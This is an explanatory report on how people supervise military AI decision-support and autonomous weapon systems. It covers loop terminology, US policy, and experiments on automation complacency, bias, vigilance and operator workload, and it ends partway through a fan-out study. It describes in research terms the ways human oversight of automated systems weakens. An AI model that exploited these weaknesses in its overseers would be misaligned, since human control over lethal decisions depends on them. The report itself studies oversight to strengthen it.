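# Military AI operators: how people supervise AI decision support, and whether the job needs a specialist

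## What does a person do when supervising a military AI system?

Most military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that helps people work through information. It picks out vehicles in drone footage, merges radar reports, drafts plans and proposes targets. *The End of the Loop* (2026), an article by the US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli, cites the scholar Anthony King's point that armed forces have mainly used AI to process data. Weapons that choose their own targets attract more attention. Software that sorts information, ranks options or recommends actions, but leaves the decision to a person, is called a decision support system. A smaller group of systems, mostly defences against rockets and missiles, can fire by themselves once a crew has switched them on.

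Armed forces put a person in charge of both kinds, and usually describe the job as approving what the machine proposes or being able to stop it. This is stop/go supervision, in which the person can only approve, veto or halt what a system proposes or does. A supervisor could do a good deal more, as we can see by following a single recommendation.

### One recommendation, from sensor to order

An air battle manager directs aircraft and other weapons from a control room or a radar plane. The US Air Force has been testing AI aids for these crews in a series of experiments called DASH. According to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, the experiments are based on a digital map of more than 50 decision points in command and control, which the Air Force uses to work out where people should decide and where automation fits. The case below is invented, but two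 of its steps come from that work.

A radar and a drone both report something moving on a coastal road, and software merges the reports into one track on the crew's display. At this stage, a crew member could already check how old the reports are, since the radar's may be from four minutes ago. They could also send the drone back for a second look, or tell the software to disregard a sensor that has been giving false returns all morning.

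The software then labels the track as a mobile missile launcher and marks it as something the crew may act against. The Air Force calls this step "perceive actionable entity", which means working out what actions are possible, permissible and desirable against an object. A person could dispute the label (a fuel truck can look much like a launcher from above) or add a fact that no sensor supplied, such as a friendly convoy due on the same road.

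The next step is to choose a weapon, or "match effectors". Suppose a fighter has an 85 per cent chance of destroying the launcher and needs nine minutes to get there, while a ship's missile has a 75 per cent chance and needs four. To rank them, the software must weigh certainty against time, using a penalty for delay that somebody has set. If it subtracts three points for each minute, the missile wins by 63 to 58. If it subtracts one point, the fighter wins by 76 to 71. A crew member with access to that setting might well change it, because the launcher has parked and the crew has time. Or the crew might add a constraint because the ship has six missiles left and needs them for its own defence.

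Finally, the display shows "ship's missile", with buttons to accept or reject it. The person accepts, and the order goes out. Somebody may still be able to cancel it for a short while.

In stop/go supervision, a person intervenes only at this last point. The supervisor has to accept the age of the radar report, the label and the exchange rate as given, and can object only by rejecting the whole recommendation, even when the label is right and only the choice of weapon is poor. The decision to accept still matters because it is the last chance to catch an error before it kills somebody, but a person who took no part in the earlier steps has little basis for making it.

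The US Army demonstrated a similar chain in 2020. In DiNapoli's account, the TITAN ground station compiled data from various sources, a program called Prometheus recognised threats in the data and produced coordinates, and another called FIRESTORM paired the targets with weapons. Each stage relied on the output of the one before, so a mistake in the first could affect the last.

### Supervisory control and the loop

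Engineers use the broader term "supervisory control" for work in which a person sets goals for a computer and follows its reports while the computer does the moment-to-moment controlling. Thomas Sheridan, the engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who did most to develop the idea, divided the supervisor's work into planning the task, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from the result. Stop/go supervision includes only limited monitoring and intervening, and none of the other three tasks. The proposal for a dedicated AI operator, a specialist who would monitor, adjust and switch AI models while others fight or command, is largely a proposal to give someone the work that stop/go supervision leaves out.

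In human-machine teaming, people and software share a task and adjust to each other while doing it. For example, if the crew reserves the ship's missiles, the software ranks the options again and warns that the fighter will now need refuelling, and the crew then moves a tanker. Officers use the phrase more loosely. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commands the squadron that runs the DASH experiments, told SIGNAL Media that in human-machine teaming the human will always be "the final decision-maker", but that description also fits a person who only presses accept.

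Politicians, lawyers and campaigners more often talk about "the loop", roughly the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. Human Rights Watch set out the usual categories for weapons in a 2012 report:

- With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves the action.
- With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person intervenes.
- With a human out of the loop, the system acts without any human input.

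In-the-loop and on-the-loop systems differ in what happens when the supervisor does nothing. If the supervisor in the coastal case steps away, an on-the-loop system destroys the launcher, whereas an in-the-loop system doesn't.

Not everyone in the military uses the terms this way. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the map of decision points, told SIGNAL Media that a human in the loop takes part in "creating the decision". With a human on the loop, he said, the computer makes all the recommendations and does the triaging, prioritising and sequencing for a person "who will then just make some final decisions". By the usual definitions, that person is still in the loop, at least for the decisions that reach them. A reader told that an Air Force crew is "on the loop" could therefore conclude that the machine will fire unless the crew objects, when Ohlund means that it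 waits for the crew's decision.

Ohlund's version makes a distinction that the standard one misses, between a crew that helps shape a recommendation and a crew that only receives it. The second crew is doing stop/go supervision.

### Levels of automation

"In", "on" and "out" offer three positions. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank, writing about remotely controlled undersea vehicles, distinguished ten. In the form that later researchers adopted, the scale runs as follows:

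1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
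10. It decides and acts with no regard to the person.

Stop/go supervision is mostly at levels 5 and 6 of the scale. The boundary between in the loop and on the loop falls between these two levels.

A single scale has the problem of giving one number to a system that does several different things. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed this by separating four functions that designers can automate independently: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. In the coastal case, the gathering is almost fully automatic, and so is the analysis that labelled two blips a "launcher". The decision is at about level 4 because the software recommends one weapon, and the action requires approval.

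Two crews can have identical accept buttons, and both can correctly be described as having a "human in the loop", yet their jobs can be very different. One crew might identify the target and choose the weapon itself, using software only to merge the sensor reports, while the other might see nothing until the software's recommendation appears.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wanted designers to choose a level of automation for each function by first considering how it would affect people's workload, their understanding of the situation, their tendency to stop checking, and the loss of skills they no longer practise. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. The scheme is a good guide to dividing work between a person and the software. It is less helpful on whether the person can change how the software does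 its part, such as how it trades time against certainty.

### What US policy requires

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can pick and attack targets without "further intervention by an operator". It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. As a contributor to Lawfare explains, the directive bans none of these weapons, contrary to a common belief, and only sets out which systems need an extra level of review.

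The directive's best-known requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive has never made clear what "appropriate" means, as Xiaodon Liang notes in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The directive is more specific about the operator's equipment. The passages DiNapoli quotes require the interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators", so that they can make informed decisions about engaging targets. It must also show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Before the department fields a new autonomous weapon, officials must verify that training and doctrine exist to help operators and commanders understand what the system does and its limits in realistic conditions. These requirements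 give operators much more than a single button, but they don't require that operators be able to adjust how a system weighs different considerations.

The directive does not cover the coastal crew, because it excludes systems that are not weapons. DiNapoli reports that Michael Meier, a senior Army lawyer, considers TITAN, Prometheus and FIRESTORM to be outside the directive for this reason. The department's general ethical principles for AI do apply, and they call for "appropriate understanding" among the people who use a system. But the detailed interface rules apply only to weapons, and people do much of the supervising on decision-support systems that those rules don't cover.

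Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies want to close this gap. In *Defining Autonomy*, they propose that software which selects targets and directs weapons should itself count as an autonomous weapon system. They expect this to cover any military AI agent whose actions can lead to a kill. However, their definition still requires that the software can work without further human intervention, so it would apparently not cover a program that waits for somebody to press accept.

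The directive may be about to change, or may already have changed without the public knowing. The last known revision took effect on 25 January 2023. In the commentary *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the 2012 original, describes the revision as the first major update in a decade. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who introduced it, however, told Breaking Defense and other reporters that it was "not a major policy change". In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September. By early December no new text was publicly known, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished one.

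The order worried some in Congress. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hasty update, including one that curtailed the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. The Senate Armed Services Committee put the human judgment requirement into its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft also specifies that this involves supervision by human operators, means of intervening or shutting a system down, a fallback to manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. Most of these give operators better ways to stop a system. The records would at least let someone find out afterwards that three points a minute had determined the choice of missile.

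### Is the loop the wrong picture?

DiNapoli wants the Department of Defense to stop talking about the loop, and points out that the term does not appear in the department's policy. One objection is that nobody can say where a loop begins and ends. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. Similarly, the coastal supervisor is in the loop for firing but out of the loop for labelling.

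A more serious problem is that the concept of a human in or on the loop sets no minimum for what that person knows or does. DiNapoli's example is C-RAM, an Army gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. A human operator authorises the engagement, but has so little time that a former operator thought the arrangement "starts to reach the limits of what humans can react to". DiNapoli writes that it makes no difference whether the human in or on the loop is awake.

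The phrase "in the loop" also draws attention to the last person to touch the controls and away from everyone who worked on the system earlier. When the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors, the Navy first blamed the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. DiNapoli's remaining objection is that the phrase places people relative to machines when war is a human activity. That objection is more about rhetoric, and it is hard to see how it would change what anyone does.

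DiNapoli instead offers "meaningful human control", which exists where a human can understand and shape a system's outcomes. People can exercise it as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors of the whole system, and less involvement in one role calls for more in another. This describes the coastal case better than the loop does, because it can include whoever set the exchange rate.

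DiNapoli's scheme does not fully escape the objection about sleeping operators, though. DiNapoli does not make the ability to intervene a condition of control, although three of the four earlier definitions that the article compares do. On this view, even a C-RAM gun running fully automatically with its operator asleep can be under meaningful human control, because engineers wrote and tested the rules it follows. DiNapoli would reply that the testing must then be more thorough, but the article gives no way to tell how much testing would make up for a given degree of operator absence. The scheme also brings back "in the loop" and "on the loop" under new names, as DiNapoli more or less concedes. The old terms are still useful, but only for specifying what the machine will do if the person does nothing.

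## Why do people stop checking a system that is usually right?

In the coastal case, the crew member who accepts "ship's missile" is the last check on a long chain of software. Someone who has seen the software get 400 recommendations right will probably check the next one less carefully. This is sensible to some extent, because checking takes time and a crew has other work. Psychologists have tried for more than 40 years to work out when it stops being sensible. Most of their evidence comes from students and pilots using flight simulators, and very little comes from soldiers.

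### Complacency, bias and two kinds of error

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, usually because it has been reliable. A complacent crew member no longer checks how old the radar report is. Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of looking for evidence oneself. A crew member with this bias might see something that looks a lot like a fuel truck in the drone's picture but fire because the software labels it a launcher.

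Complacency and automation bias overlap, because a person who has stopped checking the machine has only its advice to rely on. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on the two and explains both with a single model based on attention.

Either problem can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine raised no alert, as when the software overlooks a second launcher behind a barn and the crew never searches for one. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the crew fires at the fuel truck. A crew limited to stop/go supervision can prevent only errors of commission, however alert it is, because when the software overlooks something there is no recommendation to veto.

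People are complacent only if they check less than the situation warrants. A person who checks one recommendation in 20 will miss most of the errors, but that may still be the right amount of checking if errors are rare and do little harm, and the person has more urgent things to do. To show that people are complacent, an experiment needs some standard of how much they should have checked.

### What happens in the simulator

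*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on complacency. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed high or stayed low throughout for some people, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

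After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine performed steadily were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine's performance kept changing. Some people in the steady group had a routine that was consistently poor, so good performance can't be the whole explanation, and predictability seems to matter too.

The effect disappeared when people had only to monitor, and they caught failures efficiently however reliable the automated routine was. This suggests that complacency arises largely because tasks compete for attention, and a person with three tasks neglects the one that seems to be running well on its own. This result is also the best experimental argument for giving the monitoring to a dedicated AI operator. However, the sessions lasted only half an hour, while a military watch lasts for hours, often with far fewer failures to find.

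Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied automation bias in a similar way in a 1999 paper. Skitka gives the details in the NASA report *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and said what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges were always accurate.

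The aid gave no prompt on six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction. Students could have caught the error by checking the gauges or map, but they followed the instruction an average of 3.92 times out of six. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six.

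Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the gap between the groups "should set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. Their totals imply that they gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked, and lost about six on the 12 where it was silent or wrong. The aid is worth having if all mistakes are equally serious, but the students would have been better off without it if a mistake on one of those 12 events is more than about 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on one of the others.

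The students underrated the aid. It gave correct instructions 94 per cent of the time, but their average guess was 82 per cent. They often followed its instructions even though they believed it was wrong almost one time in five and had an infallible gauge on the same screen. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" reflects a misunderstanding of such errors and leads organisations to favour retraining when some of the causes lie elsewhere. Skitka's results fit that warning, because correcting the students' opinion of the aid would have meant telling them to trust it more.

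### Time pressure and higher automation

In a 2004 conference paper, *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, the engineer and former Navy pilot Mary Cummings argued that people tend not to look for contrary evidence once a computer has produced a solution, and that time pressure makes this worse. Military crews usually have less time than students in experiments. High levels of automation suit rigid tasks in which the system seldom fails, but Cummings advised against them in military command and control, where conditions keep changing and no decision aid is perfectly reliable.

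This is a serious problem for stop/go supervision because armed forces often buy decision aids to act faster. If the software saves ten minutes and the commander uses all ten to strike sooner, the crew has no more time to check than before. But a crew under real time pressure, such as from an incoming rocket, may be right to check less. The worst case is a crew that hurries unnecessarily, as the coastal crew would if it accepted the faster weapon without noticing that the launcher had parked.

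Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined the results of many experiments in a 2013 meta-analysis. According to National Academies slides that summarise the results, as designers automate more of a task, people look less at the underlying process and lose track of what is happening, even while the automation is working well. This makes them more likely to miss a failure.

### The automation conundrum

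Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, calls the underlying problem the "automation conundrum" in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). It concerns situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. According to Endsley's slides for *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, as designers add automation to a system and that automation becomes more reliable and robust, the people overseeing it become less likely to know the critical information and less likely to be "able to take over manual control when needed".

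Endsley's statement is about the supervisor's awareness and ability to take over, and it doesn't imply that the person and machine together perform worse. Skitka's students had the problem and still scored higher with the aid than without it. Shortening the statement to "the better the AI, the worse its human supervisor", as an argument for a new kind of operator might, therefore claims too much. The part about manual control also applies unevenly to military software. A pilot can switch off an autopilot and fly, but a crew that has received 300 ranked targets in an hour may have no way to produce them manually.

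The conundrum does not by itself favour a specialist either. An AI operator who watches a reliable system will lose awareness for the same reasons as anyone else overseeing automation, unless the job is different. It might be different because the operator has no competing tasks, or has to stay engaged to keep adjusting the models.

*War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) argues that AI needs operators who know its behaviour well, because it will fail unpredictably outside its training. The paper compares AI models to the elephants of ancient armies, which were formidable until they met something new. When Antigonus Gonatas besieged Megara in 266 BC, the defenders covered pigs in tar, set them alight and drove them at his elephants, which panicked and fled. The argument for expertise is reasonable. But a model that fails only in strange circumstances will be right nearly all the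 rest of the time, and operators stop paying attention to a model that is usually right.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this in a 1983 paper, "Ironies of Automation". The paper starts from the idea that designers automate a job because they regard people as unreliable, but then leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hard ones.

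A second irony, described in Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020), is that a person supervising automation may need more skill than somebody who did the job by hand every day, but gets less practice. The supervisor usually has to step in when something has already gone wrong, at short notice and without the full context. People who joined after the automation arrived may never have done the job by hand.

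*Helping Humans and Computers Fight Together* (2021), by the software engineer Marianne Bellotti, describes an example from military intelligence, where junior analysts label images and enter data while senior ones work out what the enemy is doing. Managers assumed that AI should take over the junior work. The analysts pointed out that everyone at each level had come up from the level below, and that hours of boring labelling had trained their judgment. An armed force that automates the labelling could have good supervisors for ten years and then have no way to train more. Bellotti worked for a company that sells AI to defence agencies, so this was not an argument against buying it.

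Designers can become complacent too. Bellotti gives the example of a computer's clock, which fails so rarely that programmers don't write checks for it. When a clock does fail, every program that relies on it is affected. Google's engineers found that many of their worst outages began this way, so they started deliberately causing small failures in their own services to make other teams prepare for them.

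### Working through the vetoes

High accuracy makes the job harder for an operator who can veto the software, because even an attentive operator's vetoes can be mostly wrong. In a hypothetical case, software makes 1,000 recommendations and 98 per cent are right, leaving 20 errors. The operator catches 90 per cent of the errors, or 18, but also rejects 5 per cent of the 980 good recommendations, or 49. Only 18 of the operator's 67 vetoes, or 27 per cent, are correct.

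The software then improves to 99.8 per cent accuracy, which leaves two errors in 1,000 recommendations. The same operator catches 1.8 of them on average but still rejects about 50 good recommendations, so fewer than 4 per cent of the vetoes are correct. The table also includes a complacent operator who catches only 30 per cent of the errors and who, we assume for now, rejects good recommendations as often as the first operator.

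| Software accuracy | Operator | Errors caught | Errors let through | Good advice rejected | Share of vetoes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | Attentive | 18 | 2 | 49 | 27% |
| 98% | Complacent | 6 | 14 | 49 | 11% |
| 99.8% | Attentive | 1.8 | 0.2 | 49.9 | 3.5% |
| 99.8% | Complacent | 0.6 | 1.4 | 49.9 | 1.2% |

The operator's skill is the same in both attentive rows. A larger share of the vetoes is wrong only because there are fewer errors to find. An operator who learns the outcomes will notice that 96 out of 100 vetoes were wrong and will probably start to veto less. But if the operator never learns the outcomes, as often happens when nobody returns to look at a target the crew didn't strike, the operator has no way to improve.

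In practice, a complacent operator also rejects good advice less often, because he or she is barely checking it. If the complacent operator rejects only 1 per cent of good advice, the 98 per cent software produces about 16 vetoes, of which six are correct. That is 38 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for the attentive operator. A commander who judged operators by the share of their vetoes that were correct would therefore rate the complacent operator higher, despite the 14 errors that operator let through.

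Whether an operator does more good than harm depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. With the 98 per cent software, the attentive operator stops 18 bad actions and blocks 49 good ones, so the operator is worth having if a bad action does at least 2.7 times as much harm as blocking a good one. With the 99.8 per cent software, the ratio rises to about 28. Bombing a wedding is easily more than 28 times as harmful as delaying a strike that could wait until tomorrow. It is much less clear that a bad action would be 28 times as harmful as failing to shoot down a missile on its way to a barracks.

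The example assumes that the operator's error rates stay constant as the software improves, which is doubtful. A good system's remaining errors are likely to be the less obvious ones, so the attentive operator's 90 per cent might well fall. Language models already tend to make such errors, producing output that is plausible but false.

### Do training and knowledge help?

Governments have mostly responded to automation bias with training. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy asks states to train the people who use military AI or approve its use, partly "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024.

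Older research suggests that experience and training don't reliably keep people checking. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and found that simple practice did not overcome it. The review also found that automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevented it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that interfaces contribute to the bias even among users as highly trained as airline pilots. Training is still useful, because a crew that doesn't know the radar report can be four minutes old won't think to check it. But a crew that knows it should check may still not do so at three in the morning.

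Two more recent experiments looked at knowledge of AI in particular. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia, France and Japan. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion that they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In some rounds they got no suggestion.

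Among people who received AI advice, those with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer. The chance was 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. They suggest that novices distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

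The curve is plausible, but the switching rates alone are not enough to support the last step. They show how often people changed their minds, and because the advice was as likely to be wrong as right, a change was a mistake about as often as it was a correction. The accuracy results are better evidence. Among people who had done badly in practice, good use of the AI's suggestions rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased. Few participants were real experts, however, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

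In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could see the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the civilians. When only the easier rounds with wrong AI advice were counted, the estimates were 8.3 per cent and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

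The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when told it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Neither factor made a significant difference among the matched civilians. If people follow a human analyst about as readily as a machine, some of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice.

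Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, including its teaching on AI, may explain the cadets' advantage, although they accept that they can't prove it. But in their analysis, a participant's AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which gives some reason for doubt. The cadets were also much better at the task before the test, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing. The adjustment accounts for practice scores, but perhaps not for everything that affects them, such as effort. The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was far more familiar.

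An even larger limitation is that neither experiment involved a system that was usually right. Participants saw ten aircraft and got bad advice about as often as good. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation bias errors when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The cadets' median time for the whole survey was 12 minutes, whereas the complacency in the 1993 experiment took about 20 minutes to appear. The design also could not detect omissions. The West Point result is encouraging about how young officers treat an unreliable system, but it is little evidence of how they would treat an excellent one after six months.

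### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite mistake of relying on a system too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion or under-reliance. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. A crew that had been checking a system too little might therefore distrust it too much after seeing it fail once.

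Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of the easier rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent, far more often than either group accepted bad advice. These figures are probably much too high. The cadets' figure is 229 rejections in 516 rounds, but the AI would have been right in only about 258 of those, so the cadets would have had to reject nearly nine out of ten correct suggestions. The number of rounds is about what one would expect if the count included every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who kept a right answer after the AI confirmed it would then count as averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

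False alarms are a better understood cause of under-reliance, and even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms when real threats are rare. Suppose that ten of every 10,000 tracks on a radar are real threats, and that an alarm detects all ten but also goes off for 1 per cent of the harmless tracks. That gives about 100 false alarms, so 10 out of every 11 alarms are false. A crew that begins to ignore the alarm has correctly learned that most alarms are false, but it will eventually ignore a real threat.

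Under-reliance can kill people just as over-reliance can. Kahn and colleagues cite the cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from the ship's own combat system. Over-reliance has a more familiar example from 2003, when Patriot missile crews trusted their system too much and shot down friendly aircraft. Armed forces may notice under-reliance less often because people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. An operator who approves a bad strike will face an investigation, but if an operator rejects a good strike on a missile launcher, perhaps nobody will connect that decision with the missile that lands the following week.

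Sometimes an operator should not intervene at all. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025), Kahn describes how the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from a carrier. The flight computer sets the angle the aircraft needs to clear the deck, and a pilot who intervenes makes a crash more likely. Under the manual, pilots should "attempt to remain out of the loop" while still monitoring the launch closely.

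## How much fast automation can one person supervise?

The Navy pilot with hands off the stick supervises one aircraft for a few seconds. Armed forces also want one person to supervise several aircraft, a hundred small robots or a steady flow of recommendations, sometimes for hours. Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines or tasks that one person can supervise before performance falls. It depends mostly on how busy each machine keeps the supervisor, which is hard to measure.

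### Measuring workload

The usual way to find out how hard people are working is to ask them. In the 1980s Sandra Hart of NASA's Ames Research Center developed the Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that NASA describes as the gold standard for measuring how much work people feel they are doing. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and performance (where a higher score means doing worse). In the full version they also compare the scales two at a time, making 15 pairs, and choose the one in each pair that mattered more. Each scale's weight is the number of times it was chosen, so the weights add up to 15.

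An air battle manager might rate mental demand at 80 out of 100 (weight 5), time pressure at 90 (weight 4), effort at 60 (weight 3), performance at 40 (weight 2), frustration at 50 (weight 1) and physical demand at 10 (weight 0), for a weighted average of about 71. Another manager doing the same work might give quite different numbers, because people don't agree on what counts as workload. The score also comes after the work is over. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that this makes it useless to a system that is supposed to adjust while the person is working.

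Another method is to give people a minor extra task and time how quickly they do it, since people with little attention to spare will be slow. Cummings did this in a simulation of the Navy's Tactical Tomahawk missile by sending the operators instant messages, which Navy ships already used. Some operators became so absorbed in the messages that they neglected the missiles, so the measurement made their performance worse.

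Physiological signals avoid this problem because sensors can record them continuously without asking the person anything. Heart rate, breathing, pupil size and brain activity can all change with workload, but heart rate can also rise because someone is frightened or has just climbed the stairs.

The last common measure is utilisation, the share of time that an operator spends working on a task. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance was significantly worse when utilisation was above 70 per cent. In one experiment, 42 US Navy personnel redirected simulated missiles in flight while doing other tasks. They had 8, 12 or 16 missiles to control, and with 16 their performance and awareness of the situation fell significantly. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline with 17 aircraft,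 compared with 10 or 11.

People struggle even with 30 per cent of their time free because the work doesn't arrive evenly. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, jobs arrive at random and vary in length. When the operator is busy half the time, the average wait is as long as an average job takes. At 70 per cent utilisation the wait is 2.3 times as long as a job, and at 90 per cent it is nine times as long. The 70 per cent figure is only a rule of thumb, but we should expect some limit well below 100 per cent.

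### Too little to do

A supervisor can also have too little to do, because people are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. Their performance declines over time, which researchers call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth first studied it systematically during the Second World War, after radar operators' performance fell during long watches. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* reports that the decline in Mackworth's two-hour task was most marked after 30 minutes, and that later researchers found it within five minutes in some demanding tasks. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15.

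That is awkward for the argument, drawn from the 1993 complacency experiment, that a dedicated AI operator with no other tasks would monitor well.

Researchers disagree about why performance declines. One explanation, which *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* calls resource depletion, is that sustained attention is stressful and demanding. Peter Hancock instead blames laboratory displays that bore people, leave them with no sense of control, and may not resemble real workplaces. According to *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019), Joel Warm and colleagues hold that automation makes the decline more likely however good the display is, because it turns an active controller into a monitor. An armed force could solve much of the problem with better design if Hancock is right, but would need to change the job or give people regular breaks if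 Warm is. An experiment with a simulated drone control task also found a decline, which gives Warm's view some support.

Some people cope with idleness better than others, though. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which participants spent four hours supervising simulated vehicles that needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted for almost half the time. Yet four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of it, and the runner-up, who scored 1 per cent below the top scorer, did well by switching attention back to the vehicles at intervals.

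An armed force could try to select people who do this, or train others to do it. But the strategy probably works better for tasks that arrive at intervals than for finding a mistake the software hasn't flagged. An operator who looks up every few minutes will deal with a request for a new route, but could easily miss a wrong label that was on the screen for 40 seconds.

### Calculating fan-out

Suppose that a robot can work alone for 90 seconds before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and that an operator then needs 15 seconds to put it right. The 90 seconds are the robot's neglect time (NT) and the 15 seconds are the interaction time (IT). Each robot takes up 15 of every 105 seconds, so one operator can look after seven of them:

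FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1 = 90/15 + 1 = 7

This operator is busy every second. To keep utilisation below 70 per cent, the operator could supervise only four robots, since five would take it to 71. The calculation also holds only if each robot needs help exactly when the operator finishes with the previous one.

Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time (WT), during which a robot needs help but isn't getting it:

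FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each robot waits 15 seconds, fan-out is 90/30 + 1, or 4. A delay no longer than the repair itself therefore cuts the number of robots one person can supervise from seven to four.

A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. The formula treats both waits as time lost to the operator. This is reasonable if the operator is looking at the wrong part of the screen, but seems too harsh if the operator is fixing another robot. Cummings and Mitchell intend the formula to give a cautious upper limit, not an exact prediction.

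They applied it to an experiment with 12 people, nine of them serving officers or officer trainees. Each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. Three people worked from a table of times, three from a graphical timeline, and three from the timeline plus recommendations for avoiding busy periods. The last three had the timeline plus software that armed and fired the weapons unless they vetoed it within 30 seconds, which put them on the loop.

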